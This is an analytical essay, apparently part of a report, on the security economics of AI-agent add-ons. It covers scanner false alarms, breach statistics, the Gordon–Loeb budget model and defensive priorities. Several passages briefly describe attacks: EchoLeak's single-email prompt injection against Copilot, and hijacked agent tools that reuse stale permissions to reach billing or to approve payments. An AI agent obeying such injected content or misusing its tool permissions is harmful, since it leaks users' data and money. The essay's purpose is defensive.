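Even a scanner that seldom makes mistakes can be wrong in most of its alarms if malicious skills are rare. Let p be the share of skills that are malicious, r the share of malicious skills that the scanner catches, and f the share of harmless skills that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are right is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a scanner catches 99 per cent of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones. At Liu and colleagues' rate, 100,000 skills would include 160 malicious ones. The scanner would catch about 158 of these and wrongly flag 4,992 of the 99,840 harmless skills, so about 3 per cent of its 5,150 alarms would be correct.

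Reducing f helps far more than raising r. If the scanner wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of harmless skills instead of 5 per cent, about 24 per cent of its alarms would be right. The share of alarms that are right also depends on how common malicious skills are in the registry. If 4.3 per cent of skills were malicious, the rate calculated above for ClawHub, 47 per cent of the original scanner's alarms would be right.

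MalSkills did much better in practice than this arithmetic predicts. Its benchmark error rate of 5 per cent implies about 7,500 false alarms among 150,108 skills, but it raised only 620 alarms, and reviewers confirmed 400 of them. The other 220 were false alarms, about 0.15 per cent of the skills. The harmless skills in the benchmark were popular ones from ClawHub, where 44 per cent of skills include scripts, compared with 12 to 16 per cent in the other sources that Holzbauer and colleagues examined. Scripts give a scanner more to flag, which may explain part of the difference between the two false-alarm rates. A company choosing a scanner should therefore measure false alarms on the kinds of add-on its staff use.

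A flagged skill with a 3 per cent chance of being malicious is still about 19 times as likely to be malicious as the average skill, so a user has good reason to choose another if one is available. But a registry that deleted every flagged skill would remove about 32 harmless ones for each malicious one. A clean result from a scanner that misses most attacks is also weak evidence that a skill is safe. At VirusTotal's overall catch rate on MalSkillBench, 125 of the 160 malicious skills would pass, and a skill that passed would have a 0.13 per cent chance of being malicious, compared with 0.16 per cent before the scan.

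### The chance of holding a malicious add-on

If someone picks 20 skills at random from a collection in which 0.16 per cent are malicious, the chance that at least one is malicious is

1 − (1 − 0.0016)^20 ≈ 3.2 per cent

The same calculation gives about 11 per cent at the rate Wang and colleagues found on ClawHub and 0.5 per cent at the rate they found on Skills.sh.

People don't install add-ons at random. Those who use well-known publishers or a company's reviewed catalogue should face a lower risk than the formula gives, because they avoid many obscure listings. Registries also remove malicious skills after reports, so someone who installs a skill that has been public for months benefits from earlier reports.

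A user who looks for a skill for a famous service is more likely to meet an impostor than one who picks a skill at random, because attackers imitate the brands that people search for, as the publisher of the 85 skills did. The risk also rises because attackers hijack add-ons that users already trust, and because an agent may install further skills that its user never chose. On ClawHub, attackers particularly targeted people who work with cryptocurrency.

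The formula also treats each choice as independent. If all 20 skills come from one publisher, they will tend to be all safe or all dangerous. The expected number of malicious skills stays the same, but fewer people have any, and those who do have more. Updates add to the risk, because the 3.2 per cent covers only the versions someone has on a given day.

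## Dividing defensive effort between the inside and the perimeter

A company that has estimated its risk from add-ons still has to decide how much of its security budget to spend on them. Money that goes into reviewing add-ons and limiting their permissions is not available for perimeter defence, meaning controls placed where outsiders enter, such as logins, firewalls and input filters. The case for putting the inside first has four steps:

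1. Add-ons start with authority that outsiders have to win.
2. Perimeter controls do not inspect what add-ons do with that authority.
3. Add-ons turn hostile often enough to matter.
4. The next dollar spent inside prevents more loss than the next dollar spent at the perimeter.

The claim about where to spend the next dollar needs its own evidence, because reducing a real, unguarded risk can cost more than the reduction is worth.

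### Authority and how outsiders win it

An unrestricted local MCP server can read the user's files as soon as the host application starts it, whereas a stranger has to find a way in. But getting in can be easy. The EchoLeak attack needed one email, and in Jiang and colleagues' experiment an outsider who had already planted text made GPT-4 produce toxic content as often as an insider did. Some add-ons also have very little authority. A remote weather service that receives only a city's name is less dangerous than a thief with an employee's password.

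A supporter of inside-first defence can answer that the EchoLeak attacker relied on access Copilot already had. If Copilot had had less access, a hostile email or add-on would have done less harm. This is a good answer, but it supports limiting the assistant's authority more than inspecting add-ons.

### What perimeter controls miss

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with government agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a hypothetical attack that bypasses the login. A company connects an outside scheduling component to its customer-support agent and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker then takes over the component. Because the agent still relies on the permissions it checked at start-up, the attacker can use account functions that should need a fresh check each time. The attacker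 then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

Logins and most input filters do not restrict add-ons, but some perimeter controls do. Okta's Salesforce account blocked the stolen Drift tokens because they came from unapproved network addresses. A review before installation is also a perimeter control in the ordinary sense, since an add-on's developer is an outsider until somebody installs it. A company that budgets separately for "inside" and "perimeter" could put that review under either heading, so it is safer to compare individual controls by the loss they prevent.

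### Verizon's breach data

In researchers' confirmed counts, between 0.16 and 0.49 per cent of listed skills were malicious. Critics of inside-first defence can add that outsiders cause most recorded breaches. Verizon's yearly Data Breach Investigations Report, *2026 DBIR* (2026), covers more than 22,000 breaches, defined as confirmed disclosures of data to an unauthorised party. Outside actors were involved in 88 per cent of them and internal actors in 12 per cent. The internal share includes honest mistakes. Deliberate misuse of privileges makes up only 3 per cent of breaches, according to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026).

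These figures are weak evidence about add-ons, because Verizon classifies actors by who started the attack rather than by whose access they used. An attacker who gets in through a supplier counts as external, so the thieves who used Drift's tokens would be in the 88 per cent.

Verizon's figures on how breaches happened are more useful.

| What happened | Share | Breaches covered |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker first got in through a software flaw | 31% | All except errors and misuse |
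| The attacker first got in with stolen or misused credentials | 13% | All except errors and misuse |
| Credential abuse at any stage | 39% | All except errors and misuse |
| Third party involved | 48% | All |

The categories overlap, so they can't be added together. Verizon counts a breach as involving a third party if the attacker exploited a flaw in a supplier's software, the supplier was holding the data, or the attacker came in through the supplier's connection. Most of the breaches that began with a software flaw are therefore also in the 48 per cent that involved a third party. Even if all of them were, about a fifth of all breaches would still have involved a third party in some other way. Of these figures, that fifth is the closest to the risk from add-ons, but it covers every kind of supplier, including many with no connection to language models.

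One employee's decision can create this kind of exposure. The security company Nudge Security describes a breach at Vercel in which the attacker used a stolen token for Context.ai, an outside service that a Vercel employee had granted access.

Part of the year-to-year change comes from how Verizon collects and sorts its data. The 13 per cent for credentials would have been 16 per cent if Verizon had not begun to count pretexting, in which an attacker builds trust with a false story, as a separate way in. Verizon also collected more data in bulk from public extortion and espionage campaigns, which probably raised the outsiders' share. The shares vary greatly by sector. Internal actors were involved in 44 per cent of breaches in public administration, where staff often send letters to the wrong person, but in 1 per cent in retail. The data run from October 2024 to November 2025, so they exclude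 the add-on attacks of 2026.

The breach data therefore neither refute nor establish the claim that add-ons become malicious often enough to matter. For a company with 20 add-ons, a 3 per cent chance of a malicious one may be tolerable if the add-ons can read only public web pages, but probably not if they can make payments.

### IBM's figures on AI breaches

IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) covers 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The Ponemon Institute, a research company, conducted the study, and IBM, which sells security products, sponsored it and analysed the results. More than 20 per cent of the organisations reported a breach that targeted an AI model or application. The most common causes were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins (27 per cent) and cloud misconfigurations affecting AI systems (27 per cent).

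Twenty per cent of 602 organisations is about 120, and 27 per cent of those is about 33, so each figure is based on a few dozen cases. IBM also groups plug-ins with APIs and applications, so the figure doesn't show how many breaches began with a plug-in. The misconfigurations are just as hard to assign to one side, because they can occur at the perimeter, such as a database left open to the internet, or inside, such as a service account with too many permissions.

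Joos (2026), in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*, reports that 92 per cent of the companies with an AI-related incident had inadequate access controls for their AI systems. Every company in the study had suffered a breach of some kind. Without a group of unharmed companies for comparison, the figure does not show that better access controls would have prevented most of the incidents.

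To see why the comparison matters, suppose 1,000 companies use AI, 100 of them have an incident, and 92 of those 100 lacked proper access controls.

| Companies without an incident that lacked controls | Incident rate without controls | Incident rate with controls |
|---|---|---|
| 828 of 900 (92%) | 92 of 920 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| 450 of 900 (50%) | 92 of 542 (17%) | 8 of 458 (1.7%) |

The 92 per cent figure is the same in both rows. In the first, poor controls are common, and companies with good ones are no safer. In the second, companies without controls have ten times the risk.

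Even the second pattern would not prove that access controls caused the difference, because companies with good controls may also have more security staff and fewer risky systems. Companies may also judge their controls more harshly after an incident. There is good reason to expect access controls to help, since they limit what a hijacked component can do, but the 92 per cent figure adds little evidence that they do.

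IBM and Verizon also disagree about how attackers most often get through the perimeter. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) notes that phishing ranked first for the fourth year running in IBM's study, while exploited flaws ranked first in Verizon's. The two organisations collect their cases differently, so a company should give its own incident records at least as much weight as either ranking.

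### What more money buys on each side

Verizon's repair figures give some support to the claim that money now does more good inside than at the perimeter. Organisations completely fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws on a US government list of those known to be under attack, down from 38 per cent a year earlier. In every year from 2022 to 2025, 60 to 70 per cent of these flaws were still open seven days after detection, despite three years of extra tools and effort. Verizon takes this as a sign of diminishing returns at current resource levels.

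But the 2025 result was poor partly because the typical organisation had 16 of these flaws to fix, up from 11 the year before. Some repairs are also much more valuable than others. Attackers were exploiting nearly half of the listed flaws almost every day, and about 80 per cent of those had been public since before 2024. A company that still has one of these old flaws on an internet-facing server can probably prevent more loss by fixing it than by reviewing another add-on.

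Work on the inside is also slow. In third-party suppliers' cloud systems, half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions were still there after almost eight months, while half of the problems with multi-factor authentication were gone within about a month. Verizon's explanation is that everyone can recognise when multi-factor authentication is missing, but deciding which of hundreds of detailed permissions are excessive is almost impossible under normal time pressure. Giving staff a specific rule, such as "no add-on may change mail-forwarding settings", may therefore achieve more than telling them to apply least privilege.

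Restricting permissions remains a promising use of defensive effort. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* cites Verizon's finding that 83 per cent of incidents in which attackers gained extra privileges did not involve exploiting a software flaw, so patching alone would not have stopped those attackers from gaining privileges. But restrictions can also reduce the useful work a system does, as CaMeL's did. Whether the next dollar is better spent inside than on the perimeter depends on what a company has already fixed.

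### The Gordon–Loeb model

Economists have a standard way to work out how much to spend. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a company with one set of information to protect. Let t be the chance that somebody attacks it, v the chance that the attack succeeds without further spending, and λ the loss if it does. They write L for tλ, so the expected loss is vL. Spending z dollars lowers the chance of success from v to S(z, v), and the net benefit is

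(v − S(z, v))L − z

Gordon and Loeb assume that every extra dollar spent on security helps, but less than the dollar before it. A company should therefore keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar. For two broad families of functions relating spending to the probability of a breach, they prove that the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss.

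The bound is easy to derive when the loss falls exponentially, as it does in one of the two families. Let E be the expected loss without new spending, and suppose that spending z leaves a loss of E·exp(−kz). The next dollar then saves kE·exp(−kz) dollars. Setting this equal to 1 gives the best amount, z\*, and its share of the expected loss:

z\* = ln(kE) / k

z\* / E = ln(kE) / (kE)

Here kE is the amount the first dollar saves. The share peaks at 1/e, when kE equals e (about 2.72). If the first dollar saves much less than $2.72, further spending soon saves less than it costs. If it saves much more, a small sum removes most of the loss.

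The largest risk does not always deserve the most money. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) describes an invented manufacturer that spends on security in steps of $1 million. Two of its databases are worth $100 million each, one with an 80 per cent chance of a breach and the other with a 20 per cent chance. Under the example's assumptions, the first $1 million spent on the riskier database cuts its chance of a breach to 10 per cent, and the company stops after spending $3 million there. Spending on the safer database reduces the risk more gradually, so the company spends $4 million on it.

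The 37 per cent limit does not always hold. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructs cases that meet Gordon and Loeb's assumptions, yet the best amount to spend approaches 50 per cent of the expected loss. With one assumption slightly weakened, it approaches 100 per cent. Willemson starts from threats that a company can remove completely for a finite sum. Replacing a dangerous add-on with a safe one can remove a threat in this way, so a company should not reject the replacement just because it costs more than 37 per cent of the expected loss.

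Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses and assume a single threat, no fixed costs and a constant chance of attack. But a company can reduce the chance of attack from add-ons by uninstalling them. Gordon and Loeb note a similar exception for employees, since restricting access reduces the number of possible attackers. Later researchers have relaxed other assumptions. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025), for example, covers attacks that arrive in bursts, such as when one publisher uploads dozens of malicious skills.

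### A budget for one company

Suppose a company expects to lose $300,000 a year to outside attacks and $200,000 a year through its add-ons. If it spends x on the perimeter and y on add-ons, both in units of $100,000, the remaining losses are

outside: $300,000 × exp(−0.5x)

add-ons: $200,000 × exp(−y)

All of these numbers are invented.

| | Outside attacks | Add-ons |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without new spending | $300,000 | $200,000 |
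| Saved by the first dollar | $1.50 | $2.00 |
| Spending stops paying at | $81,000 | $69,000 |
| Expected loss that remains | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Saving minus spending | $19,000 | $31,000 |

The first dollar prevents more loss when spent on add-ons than on the perimeter, but the company should end up spending more on the perimeter. The loss from add-ons is smaller, and each dollar removes a larger share of it, so returns there fall faster.

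If the company has less than the full $150,000, it should spend the first $29,000 on add-ons. After that, another dollar spent on add-ons saves only $1.50, the same as the first dollar spent on the perimeter, so the company should put about two-thirds of each further dollar into the perimeter and the rest into add-ons. It would divide a budget of $60,000 into about $39,000 for add-ons and $21,000 for the perimeter. The perimeter receives the larger share only when the budget exceeds about $115,000.

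These results depend heavily on the expected loss from add-ons, the number the company knows least about. The table varies only that number and holds perimeter spending at $81,000.

| Expected loss from add-ons | Best spending on add-ons | Share of the total budget |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $0 | 0% |
| $200,000 | $69,000 | 46% |
| $300,000 | $110,000 | 58% |
| $400,000 | $139,000 | 63% |

Published rates of malicious skills differ by a factor of three, even among studies that count much the same thing. An error that large could move a company from the first row to the third, so the data don't justify an exact split of effort between the inside and the perimeter.

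Spending too little on add-ons costs the company more here than spending too much. If it spends $69,000 and the true expected loss is only $100,000, it is about $19,000 worse off than if it had spent nothing. If it spends nothing and the true expected loss is $400,000, it is about $161,000 worse off than with the best budget. If the company thinks the two losses are equally likely, it should plan for their average of $250,000 and spend about $92,000.

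Fixed costs can change the answer. The company gains about $31,000 from its best spending on add-ons. If it had to pay $40,000 to set up a reviewed catalogue before any of that spending had an effect, the programme would lose money.

Some controls reduce losses from both outside attacks and add-ons. Suppose a permission check costs $18,000 and would cut each loss by 5 per cent if the company adopted it before any other measure. It would save $15,000 from outside attacks and $10,000 from add-ons, a net gain of $7,000. A manager responsible for only one of these losses would reject it, because neither saving covers the cost by itself. Limits on what an assistant can do often reduce both losses, because they restrict the harm that a stranger's email or a hostile add-on can cause. Companies that budget separately for the inside and the perimeter will tend to underfund such controls.

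The calculation also does not account for attackers changing their methods. If the company strengthens its login, some attackers may publish a malicious add-on instead, which would raise the expected loss from add-ons. The company therefore needs to repeat the estimate after a large investment on either side.

### What official guidance puts first

According to David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), OWASP lists prompt injection as the number one attack to consider when building applications on language models. That ranking does not mean that filters against prompt injection should be funded first. David C warns against any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and he recommends monitoring as well as limits on the model's tools. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal one before it succeeds.

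The NCSC also helped write the Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance, along with the US National Security Agency and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agencies say strict adherence to least privilege is critical, and tell organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access. In one of their scenarios, an attacker takes over a purchasing agent's low-risk tool, then uses the agent's excessive privileges to approve payments. A company that ranked its add-ons only by purpose would have secured that tool last.

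The agencies also want organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That would rule out an assistant like Ingrid's, which reads confidential mail. The advice is cautious but defensible for a power station or a defence ministry. A company with less at stake could compare the value of the work it would give up with the loss it would expect without the restriction.

NIST's main guidance on zero trust dates from 2020, before agents of this kind, but its recommendation of least privilege applies to them too. NCSC Ireland's *2026 NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) starts at an earlier stage, with setting rules for AI use, including tools that staff already use informally, and identifying the key assets at risk as immediate priorities for public bodies.

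The British, Australian and American advice all favours limiting what a component can do over trying to recognise every hostile one, which matches the evidence on scanners and prompt injection. The Australian guidance also recommends managing AI security within existing security programmes instead of as a separate discipline. This makes it easier to fund controls that protect both the inside and the perimeter.

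### An order of work for a small team

A small team has few hours to spare and cannot spread fixed costs over many users. Suppose its time is worth $100 an hour and a malicious skill would cost it $50,000. At Liu and colleagues' rate of 0.16 per cent, a skill picked at random carries an expected loss of $80. An hour's review would cost more than it could save, even if it never missed anything, whereas deleting the skill takes a minute. If the skill could cause a loss of $500,000, for instance by making payments, the expected loss would be $800 and an hour's review would be worthwhile.

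This suggests that a small team should remove what it doesn't need, restrict the rest and review only the most powerful add-ons. It should also deal first with the common attacks that are cheap to prevent. In Verizon's data on small and medium-sized businesses, 26 per cent of breaches began with an exploited flaw and 13 per cent with credential abuse. A sensible order is:

1. Turn on multi-factor authentication for every account, and automatic updates for anything that faces the internet.
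2. Delete unused add-ons and revoke their access tokens, because a token can remain valid after the add-on has gone.
3. Remove permissions to send, delete, pay or run code wherever the work does not need them. Where it does, require a person to confirm the action.
4. Review the few add-ons that still have such permissions, and pin them to the reviewed version.
5. Write down how to revoke each remaining token, so that anyone on the team can do it in an emergency.

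The first two steps may take a day. A team whose assistant reads mail from strangers and can also send messages or make payments should do the third step in the same week, because an attacker only needs to send it a message. A team that uses a chatbot without add-ons can stop after the first step and spend its remaining time on backups and staff training.

### An order of work for a large firm

A large firm can spread the fixed cost of reviewing an add-on across many users. If a careful review costs $1,000 and 500 employees install the add-on, the review costs $2 per installation. A private catalogue of reviewed add-ons is therefore good value for a large firm, though a five-person company could hardly justify one.

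The firm first needs an inventory that lists each agent and add-on with its owner, its access tokens and the most harmful action it could take. Verizon found that 45 per cent of employees regularly used AI on company devices, and that 67 per cent of those who used AI services there did so through accounts the company did not manage. Meanwhile, the firm has to keep patching, starting with flaws that attackers have exploited recently. Verizon estimates that the chance of renewed exploitation falls by about half after 30 days without exploitation and halves again at 90.

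The next priority is the most powerful tokens and service accounts in the inventory. One stolen token can expose a whole customer database, and the owner of an idle token loses nothing when the firm revokes it. Specific rules with deadlines, such as disabling any add-on token that nobody has used for 30 days, are likely to work better than a general review of permissions. CIS also recommends writing security requirements into suppliers' contracts, which gives the firm some influence over systems it cannot inspect.

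The firm can then build the controls that take longer. Agents that can make payments, delete records or send data outside need a permission check on every call, enforced by ordinary software. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) recommends giving agents their own identities and tightly limited permissions that the system enforces while they run. IBM sells products for this, but its advice agrees with the government agencies'. The private catalogue also belongs at this stage, as does a rule that nobody can change a system prompt or tool setting alone.

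Detection and response need money throughout, because some attacks from both inside and outside will succeed. In IBM's study, breaches that organisations contained within 200 days cost an average of $4.32 million, compared with $5.65 million for slower ones. Large and complicated breaches also take longer to contain, so SecureWorld is too confident in attributing almost all of the difference to speed. Still, a firm that can revoke a hijacked add-on's tokens within minutes will usually lose less than one that first has to find out who owns them.

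Once these basics are in place, the firm can divide new money in small steps, as the manufacturer in *Investing in Cybersecurity* does. Each quarter, the people responsible for each control estimate how much loss another $50,000 would prevent, and the money goes to the control with the highest credible estimate. To check the estimates, the firm can compare last quarter's with the results: how many exploited flaws it closed, how many permissions it removed, and how far its own testers got when they started with a stolen password or a hostile add-on.
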